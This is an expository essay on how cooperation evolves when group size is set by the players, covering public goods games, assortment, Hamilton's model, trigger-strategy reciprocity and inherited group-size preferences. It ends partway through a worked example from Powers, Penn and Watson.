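# Choosing Group Size: How Cooperation Evolves When Players Form Their Own Groups

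## Cooperation in groups and the question of who sets their size

The theory of cooperation is about how individuals come to make sacrifices that benefit others, when those who make none enjoy the same benefit. The problem arises wherever creatures live together. A microbe that releases a digestive enzyme feeds its neighbours as well as itself, a lion can hang back while others bring down the buffalo, and a fisherman who limits his catch leaves more fish for those who don't. Much of the theory concerns groups, and in most of that work, group size strongly affects whether members cooperate.

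Most modellers set group size themselves. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025), an evolutionary study of such games, uses groups of five mainly because most earlier studies did. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) tests every size from 3 to 16, but the modellers fix the size for each simulated population. Real group sizes vary a great deal. Peña's *Group-Size Diversity in Public Goods Games* cites field counts of lions, wolves, killer whales and humans whose group sizes are heavily skewed. These sizes arose as individuals joined, left, stayed away or drove others off, and some individuals may have inherited a preference for company or solitude. Group size is called endogenous when it results in this way from the players' own choices or inherited traits. The question is whether populations then settle on sizes at which they cooperate a lot.

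### Two games

In an n-person Prisoner's Dilemma, n players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Eriksson and Lindgren, in *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, use a somewhat stricter definition, which requires that a player's payoff rises with the number of others who cooperate, that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating for any given number of cooperating others, and that the group's total payoff rises whenever one player switches from defecting to cooperating. Real cases are most likely to violate the last condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of a common pasture that can feed a few cows without harm, so total welfare peaks well before every herdsman keeps his cow at home.

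The linear public goods game is the standard special case. Each player either pays a cost c into a common pot or pays nothing. The pot is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all n members, whether or not they contributed. If k members contribute, a defector receives rck/n and a contributor receives rck/n − c. If everyone contributes, each player earns c(r − 1). A player gets back r/n of each unit they contribute, a fraction economists call the marginal per capita return. As Peña notes, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as r lies between 1 and n. Once r exceeds n, the dilemma disappears because contributors get back more than they put in from their own contribution.

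Suppose each player can contribute one unit, and contributions are multiplied by r = 3 and shared equally among the group. A contributor gets back 1.5 units from their own contribution in a pair, a net gain, but only 0.6 in a group of five, a net loss. If everyone contributes, each player earns a net 2 units in either group.

| Other members who contribute | Pair: contribute | Pair: defect | Five: contribute | Five: defect |
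|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | – | – | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | – | – | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | – | – | 2 | 2.4 |

Contributing is better by 0.5 in every row for the pair and worse by 0.4 in every row for the group of five. The advantage disappears at three members, where each contributed unit returns exactly one unit to the contributor.

This effect of size depends on the assumption that a contribution produces 3 units of benefit in total, however many people share them. That fits a carcass better than an alarm call, which is just as loud no matter how many people hear it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan and Brooks argue that in realistic public goods problems the temptation to defect grows with the number of players who already cooperate, not with the total number of players, because each further unit of the good is worth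 less. Where they are right, a small group has no advantage of the kind shown in the table.

The left half of the table is also easy to misread. When one member of a pair contributes and the other does not, the contributor gets 0.5 and the defector 1.5. Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, point out that defectors generally earn more than the contributors in their own group, even when r is above n. But a self-interested player cares only about whether switching would raise their own payoff, not about who earns more within the group. Evolution is less simple, because it depends on how the types' payoffs compare across the whole population.

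### How strategies spread

The usual rule for that comparison is the replicator dynamics, under which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common, and faster the larger their surplus. The "population" may be one of genes or of habits that people imitate. For the linear game in groups that form at random, with x as the share of cooperators, the rule comes down to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · c(r/n − 1).

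Only the last factor can change sign. With r = 3 and c = 1, it is 0.5 in pairs, so cooperators increase from any starting share until everybody cooperates. In groups of five it is −0.4, so cooperators disappear.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant cannot displace it once nearly everyone follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the formal condition for two-player games. For every possible mutant, the strategy must either earn more against itself than the mutant earns against it, or tie on that comparison and earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. The idea also applies to larger groups. In random groups of five, defection is stable because a lone contributor gets −0.4, while the defectors in her group get at least 0.6 and defectors elsewhere get 0. Cooperation is unstable because a lone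 defector gets 2.4, while everyone else in the population gets about 2. Some games, such as rock-scissors-paper, have no stable strategy, and a population playing one of them may keep changing indefinitely.

Peña proves that in the linear game, if group sizes vary but cooperators and defectors are equally likely to land in each size, only the average size matters. Suppose half the groups are pairs and half have eight members, so the average size is five. Four in five individuals live in the large groups, where contributing loses 0.625, and one in five lives in a pair, where it gains 0.5. On average, contributing loses 0.4, the same as when every group has five members. Small groups therefore help cooperators in this game only if cooperators are found in them more often than defectors are. With nonlinear benefits, variety in size can itself make a difference.

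### Assortment

Groups of the same size can differ in how much they cooperate. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports an experiment in which people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of five. Some groups settled into lasting high cooperation and others into lasting low cooperation. A player therefore has reason to care about who is in the group as well as how large it is.

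Assortment is the degree to which cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, measure it by counting companions. Let e<sub>C</sub> be the average number of cooperators among the other n − 1 members of a cooperator's group, and e<sub>D</sub> the same number for a defector. If each contribution costs c and produces a total benefit b, which is rc in the notation above, cooperators increase when

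e<sub>C</sub> − e<sub>D</sub> > cn/b − 1.

In a group of five with r = 3, the right-hand side is two thirds. A cooperator therefore needs, on average, two thirds of a cooperator more among her four companions than a defector has among his. Random grouping gives a difference of zero, because both types have the same average number of cooperating companions. Complete segregation gives a difference of four, well above the threshold. If every group contains exactly one cooperator, cooperators lose however large r is, because every defector has one cooperating companion and the cooperators have none.

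Many familiar explanations of cooperation, such as kinship and reciprocity, can be read as ways of producing this difference, and choice of group size might be another.

### Hamilton's result on random groups

In 1975 the British biologist William Hamilton asked what grouping could achieve without assortment. In his model an altruist gives up k units of fitness and adds K units to the joint fitness of her n − 1 companions. Individuals gather at random into groups, interact once and reproduce. Their offspring enter a common pool, from which the next generation's groups form at random. The altruist gets no share of her own gift, so giving lowers her fitness whatever the group size. Biologists call this strong altruism. In weak altruism the giver's own share exceeds what she gives up, as it does for our contributor in a pair.

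Each extra altruist raises her group's output by K − k, so groups with many altruists send more offspring into the pool. Within a mixed group, though, an altruist does worse than a selfish member by k + K/(n − 1). She loses k by helping, and she receives K/(n − 1) less because she benefits from every altruist in the group except herself.

The balance between the two depends on between-group variance, which is how much groups differ in their share of altruists. If altruists make up a share q of the population and selfish individuals a share p, random grouping produces a variance of pq/n, where n is group size. With equal shares, the variance is 0.125 for pairs, 0.05 for groups of five and 0.0025 for groups of a hundred. Selection between groups is therefore stronger when groups are small, but this does not by itself show that small groups favour altruism.

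In the groups Hamilton models, altruism that returns nothing to the altruist cannot spread, whatever the group size. Khan works through the algebra in an essay that borrows Hamilton's title, *Innate social aptitudes of man*. The algebra rests on an equation by George Price that splits evolutionary change into a part between groups and a part within them. When the two parts are added, every term in K cancels, and so does group size. The change in the altruists' share, multiplied by average fitness, is −kpq. Shrinking the groups raises the variance between them, but it also raises K/(n − 1), the altruist's disadvantage within its group, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

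With assortment the answer changes. Let F be the correlation between two random members of the same group, so that F = 0 means random company and F = 1 means complete segregation. Altruism then spreads if K/k > 1/F. An altruist who gives 3 at a cost of 1 needs a correlation above one third. Santos and Szathmáry (2008), in *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, illustrate how hard the random case is. In a simulated population of 240, in groups of four, with K twice k, they introduced an altruistic variant more than 250,000 times, and it always died out in the end. (It could persist when they tied it closely to other genes whose diversity benefited the group, which is the point of their paper.)

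The result also depends on groups breaking up within a generation. *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups* (Fletcher and Zwick, 2004) showed that if random groups stay together for longer, reproduction inside them can create the assortment that was missing at the start. Hamilton's assumption of asexual reproduction matters even for short-lived groups. *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024) found that strong altruism can spread if every offspring must have two different parents from the same group. In a pair, for example, both members are parents of every child, so the selfish one gains no advantage over the other, while pairs with more altruists have more children.

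### Why defectors follow

A player with some influence over group size can thus aim for a group small enough that her share of the return on her own contribution covers its cost, or for a group with a higher proportion of cooperators. At first, cooperators should favour small groups and defectors large ones. In a population that is half cooperators, with r = 3 and co-players drawn at random, a cooperator's expected payoff is 1.25 in a pair and 0.8 in a group of five, while a defector's is 0.75 in a pair and 1.2 in a group of five. One might therefore hope that the two types would separate into groups of different sizes.

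If cooperators leave to form smaller groups, defectors have a reason to follow them. Suppose the cooperators withdraw into groups of four, where full cooperation earns each of them 2. The defectors left behind now earn nothing, but a defector who takes a place in one of the new groups earns 2.25, and the three cooperators there drop to 1.25. If the other defectors follow, the small groups end up with the same mixture as before, and defection spreads there as well because the group size of four is still larger than the multiplication factor of three.

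People behave much like this in laboratory experiments. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2019), a survey of 62 papers, describes an early experiment in which subjects could move freely between groups. Free-riders tried to get into the cooperative groups, and the cooperators left to start new ones. So besides showing that small or well-composed groups cooperate more, one has to show what keeps defectors out of them or makes defecting in them a bad idea.

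### Four ways to affect the size of a group

A player may inherit a preference for groups of a certain size as part of the same genotype or strategy that makes it cooperate or defect. The player need not recognise anyone or remember anything. Whether the preference helps cooperation depends on whether the individuals that cooperate also come to prefer small groups. In 2005 Eriksson and Lindgren, who modelled players that cooperate as long as enough others do, conjectured that such preferences might lead populations to the group sizes best suited to cooperation.

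Players may also stay out of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a baboon that grooms itself instead of trading grooming with a partner who may do a sloppy job. Group size then changes as a by-product of players' decisions to stay out. If three of the five players invited to our game decline, the remaining two form a pair, and each does better by contributing. Hauert and Szabó note this effect in a model with "loners", who prefer a small fixed income to taking part.

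Choosing or leaving partners is more selective, since a player can avoid one group and still join another. Sometimes players are choosing a public good more than the people who share it. In *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation*, each player picks one of several public resources, which divides the players into subgroups of varying size. Whether players choose partners or resources, popular groups grow, and in the linear game this makes contributing to them less worthwhile. Defectors can also follow cooperators most easily when players can choose or leave groups in this way.

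Rules of entry and exclusion let existing members control who belongs to the group, so a cooperator can affect a defector's movements as well as her own. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* combines this control with individual choice by letting groups expel members and players decline to take part. To admit only cooperators, members must be able to identify them beforehand or detect defectors soon after they join. A cap on group size doesn't require this knowledge. With r = 3, a limit of two would give any self-interested player a reason to contribute.

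## Models in which group size is imposed

Modellers who set group size themselves can still compare sizes by letting strategies evolve in a population whose groups are all one size, then starting again with another. Players in these models choose nothing about their groups, but the comparison shows what the options would be for players who could choose. Small groups usually do better, but there are many exceptions, and some are directly relevant to what size a population would settle on.

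### Reciprocity in larger groups

In the one-shot public goods game, defectors win whenever the group has more members than the multiplication factor. If the same group plays repeatedly, a player can cooperate on condition that others do. With one partner, the player only has to consider whether that partner cooperated last time. In a larger group, the player also has to decide how many defectors to tolerate. A player using a trigger strategy cooperates as long as at least k other members cooperate. In a group of n, a trigger of 0 means unconditional cooperation, and a trigger of n means unconditional defection, because there are only n − 1 others.

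In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded that reciprocal strategies have difficulty evolving in groups of more than a few members. The public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1 shows why. Suppose groups play ten rounds on average and everyone is either a defector or a strict reciprocator, who contributes in the first round and continues only if everybody else contributed. In a group of five, a reciprocator earns 0.4 less in the first round than a defector would in her place. She then earns 2 in each of the nine later rounds, but only if the other four members are also reciprocators. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population, she does better than a defector when 18x<sup>4</sup> > 0.4, or when x is above 39%.

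In a group of twenty, she loses 0.85 in the first round and needs all nineteen other members to follow the same rule. The condition becomes 18x<sup>19</sup> > 0.85, so x has to exceed 85%. Longer games help, but not by much. Lowering the threshold to 39% would take about 30 million rounds. Under a more tolerant rule, cooperation would survive an occasional defector, but that defector could then exploit the cooperators for the whole game.

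The calculation also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else did. In *When is bigger better?*, a review of group size and helping, Powers and Lehmann (2016) doubt that this holds in large groups. A vampire bat that shares blood with a hungry neighbour can expect help in return if the neighbour remembers. As the group grows, each member has more interactions to keep track of, and any one act of help has less influence on how the others behave.

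Part of the problem might be that players must give everything or nothing. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* lets players vary how much they give, so a reciprocator can respond to one defector by giving somewhat less. Reciprocity then persists from a far wider range of starting populations. But it is still hard for reciprocity to get started among unconditional defectors, and this is realistic only when the marginal per capita return is close to its maximum.

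Larger groups make reciprocity easier in at least one setting. Duffy and Xie (2016) consider a population of fixed size whose anonymous members are randomly regrouped every round and defect from then on once they have seen a defection. In larger groups more people witness each defection, so the punishment spreads faster and reaches the original defector sooner. If players are patient enough, this makes a norm of cooperation easier to sustain as groups grow. The result shows when rational players would keep to an existing norm, but it does not explain how the norm would arise. Real people seem to find cooperation harder in larger groups even when the incentives are comparable. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) held constant how patient players must be for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and their subjects still cooperated less as the number of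 players rose.

### Pairs, threes and fours compared

In Eriksson and Lindgren's 2005 model, games go on forever and a strategy's fitness is its average payoff per round, so losses in the first few rounds don't affect fitness. One can also read the model as a single round that players enter after negotiating binding contracts. Under either reading, its assumptions favor cooperators in large groups, which makes it useful for finding an effect of group size that doesn't come from early losses.

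When k of the other n − 1 members cooperate, a cooperator and a defector receive

V(C|k) = k/(n − 1)

V(D|k) = [Tk + P(n − k − 1)]/(n − 1).

P is what each player gets if all defect, and T is what a lone defector gets among cooperators, with 0 < P < 1 < T < 2. Each member of a fully cooperative group earns 1, whatever the group's size.

When T = 1.2 and P = 0.2, the formulas mean that everyone starts with 0.2, and a cooperator gives up 0.2 to provide benefits worth 1 in total, which the other members share equally. Defecting therefore earns exactly 0.2 more per round than cooperating, whatever the group's size and whatever the others do. Any difference between group sizes must come from how players react to one another.

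In the first round everybody cooperates except the unconditional defectors. Players who see fewer others cooperating than their trigger then switch to defection, which may lead others to switch, and so on until nobody wants to switch. In a group of five with triggers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and one unconditional defector, each of the four cooperators sees three others cooperating, which is too few for the player with trigger 4. Once he defects, the player with trigger 3 sees only two cooperators and defects as well, and then the last two follow. If the player with trigger 2 had trigger 1 instead, he and the other player with trigger 1 would have kept cooperating.

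Now suppose that a share x of the population are conditional cooperators with trigger 1 and the rest are defectors. In pairs, a conditional cooperator earns 1 with another conditional cooperator and 0.2 with a defector, while a defector earns 0.2 with either type. Conditional cooperators therefore replace the defectors, and the average payoff rises to 1.

In a group of three, a conditional cooperator affects the outcome in different ways depending on her two companions. If both are defectors, she gets 0.2, as a defector would in her place. If exactly one is a conditional cooperator, her presence makes cooperation possible, and she gets 0.5 where a defector would get 0.2. If both are conditional cooperators, they would cooperate without her, so she gets 1 where a defector would get 1.2. She gains 0.3 with probability 2x(1 − x) and loses 0.2 with probability x<sup>2</sup>. These balance when

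0.6(1 − x) = 0.2x,

which gives x = 0.75. A defector earns 0.2 plus an extra 1 whenever both companions are conditional cooperators, so the average payoff is 0.2 + 0.75<sup>2</sup> = 0.7625.

In a group of four, two cooperators earn only a third each, because each one's gift is now split three ways. A conditional cooperator who makes cooperation possible gains 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.13. She still loses 0.2 whenever two or three of her companions would have cooperated anyway. The balance is

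0.4(1 − x)<sup>2</sup> = 0.6x(1 − x) + 0.2x<sup>2</sup>,

or 4x<sup>2</sup> − 7x + 2 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is x = 0.36, and the average payoff is 0.41.

These mixtures are stable because when conditional cooperators become rarer, each of them is more often the one who makes cooperation possible, so their numbers recover. The rest of the table gives the results of the same calculation for some larger groups. Some conditional cooperators are in groups with too few others like them to cooperate, so the table also shows how many members of the population do cooperate.

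| Group size | Trigger of the conditional cooperators | Their share of the population | Share actually cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 70% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1 | 36% | 27% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1 | 13% | 6% | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2 | 27% | 14% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 2 | 17% | 6% | 0.25 |

Going from two players to five destroys nearly all the cooperation. But groups of seven do better than groups of five, and the reason is that a different trigger takes over. In a group of seven, two cooperators would earn a sixth each, less than the 0.2 they get by defecting, so a player with trigger 1 would be accepting a bad deal. Three cooperators earn a third each. Conditional cooperators with trigger 2 hold out for that third member, and whoever completes the trio gains about 0.13, compared with 0.05 for someone who completes a pair in a group of five. (Six is a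 borderline case, in which a cooperating pair earns exactly 0.2 each.)

Molander (1992), in *The Prevalence of Free Riding*, worked out the general pattern. As Eriksson and Lindgren present it, his theorem divides the possible values of P into intervals with edges at 1/(n − 1), 2/(n − 1) and so on. If P lies between (k − 1)/(n − 1) and k/(n − 1), for k up to n − 2, there are two possible outcomes. One is an evolutionarily stable mixture of defectors and conditional cooperators with trigger k, like those in the table. The other is a fully cooperative population with various triggers, which defectors can't invade but which isn't evolutionarily stable. If P is above (n − 2)/(n − 1), only the cooperative outcome is possible.

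For pairs, the top interval covers every value of P from 0 to 1, but it begins at two thirds for groups of four and at eight ninths for groups of ten. This is why Molander regards two-person games as a different kind of game from those with three or more players. As groups grow, the conditional cooperators' share in the stable mixtures shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the average payoff approaches P, the payoff everyone would get if no one cooperated.

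Defectors can sometimes invade even when groups are pairs. While everybody cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn as much as conditional ones, so they can become common by chance. With T = 1.2 and P = 0.2, a defector can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than 80% of the population.

### Frequent mutation

Molander's analysis assumes that mutations are rare enough for the population to settle between them. Eriksson and Lindgren's main finding is that settling can take an extremely long time. When P is just below k/(n − 1), the player who completes a group of k + 1 cooperators gains almost nothing by cooperating. Conditional cooperators are then scarce, everyone earns about P, and selection between strategies is weak. In groups of four, the recovery time after a small disturbance grows without limit as P approaches one third, so a mutant that would eventually die out may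 still be present when the next one appears.

Eriksson and Lindgren therefore added mutation to the model. In each generation, offspring replace a tenth of the population, and each has a small probability of receiving a random trigger level instead of its parent's. The population still ends up close to Molander's mixture in the lower and middle parts of each interval of P, but near the upper edges it can cooperate far more than he predicted.

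Sometimes the population settles into a steady state in which many trigger levels coexist and unconditional defectors are almost absent. In other cases it cycles. In groups of six with T = 1.6, P = 0.33 and a mutation probability of one in ten thousand, cooperation lasts for long periods, during which all the conditional strategies earn the same. Selection therefore favors none of them, and mutation slowly changes the mix of triggers until defectors can invade. Defectors then dominate for a while, alongside conditional cooperators with trigger 2, as Molander's theorem predicts. Eventually players with trigger 5, who cooperate only if everybody does, increase at the defectors' expense and cooperation returns. A mutation rate ten times lower makes the cycle about ten times longer.

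Mutation can also stabilize cooperation where Molander found it precarious. In the highest interval of P, a fully cooperative population becomes a stable state, dominated by players with trigger n − 1. This is probably because mutation keeps introducing defectors. In this interval, cooperators in a group with even one defector earn less than they would if they all stopped cooperating, so the strictest conditional cooperators do best whenever a defector is present.

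These effects complicate the comparison of group sizes, because larger groups have more edges for P to be near. Groups of three have one edge, at 0.5, and groups of ten have eight. With T = 1.2 and a mutation probability of one in ten million, Eriksson and Lindgren found that groups of three behaved as Molander's theorem predicts. Groups of five, seven and ten also had cooperative regions that his theorem doesn't predict. As group size increased, these regions became larger and more numerous, while the topmost interval shrank. So a larger group cooperates more than a smaller one for some payoffs and less for others. For instance, a P of 0.24 is far from the only edge for groups of three, but just under an edge for groups of five.

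The outcome also depends on the initial population. The simulations of groups of four that began with only defectors ended with little cooperation in two large regions of the payoff values. When Eriksson and Lindgren began with only trigger-3 players, cooperation survived in most of one region and parts of the other. A population may thus sustain cooperation at a group size where it could not have evolved from defection. If players could change the size of their groups, cooperation that evolved in smaller groups might survive as the groups grew.

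These results depend on some strong assumptions. Mutation produces every trigger level equally often, so the strict strategies that sustain cooperation are always available. Eriksson and Lindgren say the main limitation is that the groups last a very long time. In short games, the payoff lost in the first rounds matters again, and this loss is greatest in the large groups for which the new results are most encouraging.

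### Finite populations

The 2005 calculations also assume a population so large that chance averages out. In *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, published the following year, Eriksson and Lindgren made both mutation and selection random for the same groups of six that had gone through cycles. Under random selection, each new generation is a sample from the offspring of the last, so a strategy can become more or less common by chance.

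Randomness in mutation did little more than add some noise, but randomness in selection had a much larger effect. With a hundred million individuals, the cycles looked as before. With a million, they were still recognisable, but their length varied. With ten thousand, they broke down, and the population switched between irregular cycles and calmer periods in which three or more strategies coexisted. Eriksson and Lindgren suspect that these calmer states also exist in the model without chance, but that a population there rarely comes close enough to reach them. They left the question open.

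Even in a population of ten thousand, which is larger than a troop of baboons or a village, a new mutant appears only about once in ten generations with these settings. The regular cycles of the 2005 paper are therefore a poor guide to small populations. But where the model without chance leads to a steady state, a large finite population also settles near that state and fluctuates around it, more widely the smaller the population.

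### One-shot games with other kinds of benefit

In a repeated game, a contribution can leave the contributor better off because of how others respond to it, but in a single encounter between unrelated players it can do so only through the contributor's own share of what it produces. Powers and Lehmann express this share as the marginal product of helping (the increase in the whole group's output from one more unit of help) divided by the number of members, n. In the linear game the marginal product is constant, so the share falls as 1/n.

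Powers and Lehmann doubt that many real public goods are linear. Yeast cells cooperate to break sucrose down into glucose, but their growth rate is proportional to the glucose concentration to the power 0.15, so doubling the glucose makes them grow only 11% faster. Similarly, a second sentinel is unlikely to double a group's chance of spotting a predator. When returns diminish from the start, as in these examples, a helper's own benefit falls even faster with group size than in the linear game.

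Other goods are worth nothing without a certain amount of help. Bark beetles must attack a conifer in large numbers to overcome its resin, and adding a few beetles to an attack that is far too small makes no difference. In such cases the marginal product first rises with group size and then falls, and a helper's own benefit is greatest at an intermediate size. A player who wanted to live among cooperators would then benefit from avoiding both the smallest and the largest groups.

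Threshold games are an extreme case of this. Suppose a good is worth b to each member, whatever the group size, but is produced only if at least three members each pay a cost c. One member's contribution then determines whether the good is produced only if exactly two others contribute. The probability of this depends on the share of contributors in the population. Its maximum is 100% in a group of three, when everyone else contributes, 44% in a group of four, 37.5% in a group of five, and 31% in a group of ten. Contributors can therefore persist in groups of ten only if c is less than 31% of b, while in groups of three they can persist whenever c is less than b, provided there are enough of them to begin with.

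*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* uses these probabilities to show that when the threshold is intermediate, shrinking the group helps cooperation but enlarging it does not. Shrinking the group down to the threshold makes every contributor indispensable. Enlarging it makes the threshold relatively low, and cooperation does survive over a wide range of costs when the threshold is low, as it does when the threshold is close to the group size, but in a larger group any one contribution is less likely to be decisive. The paper adds that if group size can itself evolve, groups might come to have exactly as many members as the threshold requires, which for the bark beetles could still be a large number.

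### Groups of different sizes

The models so far give every group in the population the same number of members. Peña's finding that variation around a given average has no effect is specific to the linear game. Even with players assigned to groups at random, variation matters if each contribution is worth w times as much as the one before it. The advantage of contributing in groups of size n becomes

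(b/n)(1 − x + wx)<sup>n−1</sup> − c,

where b is now the value of the first contribution.

Suppose that the first contribution is worth 10c and each later contribution is worth half as much as the one before. If all groups have five members, the first contributor gets back 2c from her own contribution, the second gets back c, and any later contributor gets back less than c. The population settles at 32% contributors. If equal numbers of pairs and groups of eight replace the groups of five, the average group size stays the same. In a pair, a player always gains by contributing, since even the second contributor gets back 2.5c. In a group of eight, she gains only if nobody else contributes. Most individuals are now in the larger groups, yet the share of contributors rises to 41%, because the gain in the pairs outweighs the loss in the larger groups.

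Variation in group size also helps when contributions reinforce each other. If each contribution is worth one and a half times the last, starting from 2.5c, the population ends up with either everyone or no one contributing, depending on where it starts. Contributors need an initial share of 38% to take over with groups of five, and 32% with the mixture of pairs and eights. Peña proves that, for a given average size, variation in this game never makes things worse for contributors, whether returns diminish or increase. His proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an upward-curving function is higher than the function's value at the average. The function here is group size multiplied by the advantage of contributing.

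Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of games. They find that more variable group sizes favour cooperation in public goods games without a threshold. The results are more complicated for threshold games and for commons dilemmas, in which an extra member never benefits the others, even by cooperating.

The effect of variation in such comparisons depends on which average is held constant. In the mixture of pairs and eights, the average group has five members, but the average individual lives in a group of 6.8. If instead half of all individuals live in pairs and half in groups of eight, the average individual lives in a group of five. In the linear game with r = 3, a contributor then gets back 0.94 of each unit on average, compared with 0.6 if every group has five members. So variation helps even in the linear game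 if the average group size that individuals experience stays the same.

When players choose their groups, the groups will usually differ in size, and this variation alone may raise cooperation, even if cooperators and defectors have the same preferences. To attribute higher cooperation to players' preferences, one has to compare the outcome with a population that has the same distribution of group sizes but assigns players to groups at random.

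Broom and colleagues also ask how existing members fare when someone joins. By their definition of a social dilemma, another defector never makes anyone better off, while another cooperator may or may not. In the example with halving returns, two cooperators receive 7.5c each before costs. If a third joins and contributes, each receives 5.8c, so the first two are better off without her. Members who could control entry might therefore keep their group smaller than they would need to just to exclude defectors.

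### The 2005 conjecture

Eriksson and Lindgren considered varying group sizes only in the closing paragraph of their 2005 paper, where they conjectured that inherited size preferences might lead to groups that suit cooperation. They expected this only for some payoffs, and thought a stable degree of cooperation would be hard to attain if sizes varied without such preferences. They announced a study of dynamic group formation in the n-person Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not seem to have appeared. A search for it turns up only the 2006 paper, in which group size is again fixed.

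Differences between the games may explain why the pessimistic half of the conjecture seems at odds with Peña's results. His players either contribute or don't. In Eriksson and Lindgren's game, a player also needs the right trigger, which depends on group size. With P = 0.2, a trigger of 1 works in groups of up to five. In a group of eight, a player with that trigger accepts a single cooperating partner and a payoff of one seventh, when she could get 0.2 by defecting. A trigger of 2 suits the group of eight, but in a group of three it ends all cooperation as soon as one member defects. A player who uses the same trigger in every group will therefore often have the wrong one. Players who could adjust their trigger to group size would avoid this problem, so the pessimism may be partly due to how simple the strategies are.

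The worked example gives the optimistic half some support. In groups of three, everyone earns 0.7625 on average. If one conditional cooperator instead plays in a pair with a randomly drawn partner, she meets another conditional cooperator three times in four and earns 1, and otherwise earns 0.2. Her average is 0.8, so she gains by moving. A defector who makes the same move sees his payoff fall to 0.2. When the move is from groups of four, the conditional cooperator's payoff rises from 0.41 to 0.49, and the defector's again falls to 0.2. Unlike in the one-shot public goods game, defectors here have no reason to follow cooperators into smaller groups, because a conditional cooperator will stop cooperating with them.

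This depends on the defector having to stay with the partner she has exploited. If she could find a new one after every round, she would earn 1.2 from each conditional cooperator she met, and small groups would attract her too. The payoffs are also scaled so that a fully cooperative group earns 1 per head at any size, whereas a lion that left a large pride for a single companion would probably lose some advantages of living in a larger group. Finally, the calculation covers only one player moving once. As the preference spreads, everyone's prospects in groups of each size change, and tracking those changes requires an evolutionary model like the one Simon Powers, Alexandra Penn and Richard Watson later built for a different game.

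## Models in which a preference for group size is inherited

In *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it*, Powers, Penn and Watson (2011) simulated a population of the kind Eriksson and Lindgren had in mind, whose members inherit both a behavior and a preference for a certain group size. The players are simpler than those in the 2005 model. They have no triggers, so each one either always cooperates or always defects, and none can respond to a defection by withdrawing cooperation. Cooperation can therefore spread only because of who shares a group with whom.

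### Two inherited traits

Each of the 1,000 individuals carries two genes. One determines whether it cooperates or defects. The other sets its preferred founding size, from 1 to 40, which is the number of individuals that start a group. Reproduction is asexual, so offspring inherit both genes together.

At the start of a cycle, individuals form groups with others that prefer the same size. Cooperators can't identify each other, so individuals with the same preference are grouped at random. The groups then grow for five generations, and those with more cooperators grow faster. Everyone then disperses into a common pool, 1% of individuals mutate, and the next cycle begins. Nine in ten mutations raise or lower the size preference by one, and the rest switch whether the individual cooperates. Each run lasts 6,000 cycles. The British biologist John Maynard Smith introduced this kind of life cycle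 in 1964, in a model of mice that founded colonies in haystacks. Most later versions kept the founding size constant.

Group members earn payoffs in pairwise encounters. A cooperator produces a benefit b for itself and another b for its partner, at a cost c. If both cooperate, they split the cost.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator gets | b − c/2 | b − c |
| Defector gets | b | 0 |

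If b is between c/2 and c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If b is larger than c, it is a Snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. With c = 1, Powers and his co-authors used b = 0.9 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and b = 1.1 for the Snowdrift game.

Members meet at random, so if a share p of the group cooperates, a cooperator earns p(b − c/2) + (1 − p)(b − c) on average and a defector earns pb. (The paper's equation puts a minus sign in front of the defector's payoff. This looks like a slip, because the payoff table implies a plus and Powers (2010), in *Social Niche Construction*, his doctoral thesis, prints one.)

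### One cycle worked through

Suppose half the population cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 0.9. Half of the cooperators and half of the defectors prefer pairs, and the rest prefer very large groups. In a very large group, about half the members cooperate, so cooperators earn 0.15 and defectors earn 0.45.

Pairs vary more in composition than the large groups do. Two cooperators earn 0.4 each, and two defectors earn nothing. In a mixed pair the cooperator earns 0.15 and the defector 0.45, just as in the large groups. Each player's partner is equally likely to be of either type, so cooperators in pairs average 0.275, more than the defectors' 0.225, even though they earn less than the defector in every mixed pair.

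Yet a preference for pairs is a disadvantage at first, because the average individual earns 0.25 in a pair and 0.30 in a large group. The first cooperator in a pair raises the average payoff from 0 to 0.3, while a second raises it only to 0.4. Random pairing puts two cooperators together in a quarter of the pairs, where the second adds little, and leaves another quarter with none.

To see when this changes, suppose numbers grow in proportion to payoffs, so a payoff of 0.15 means 15% growth per generation.

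| | Pairs | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff in the first generation | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Growth over the first cycle (five generations) | 3.12-fold | 3.06-fold |
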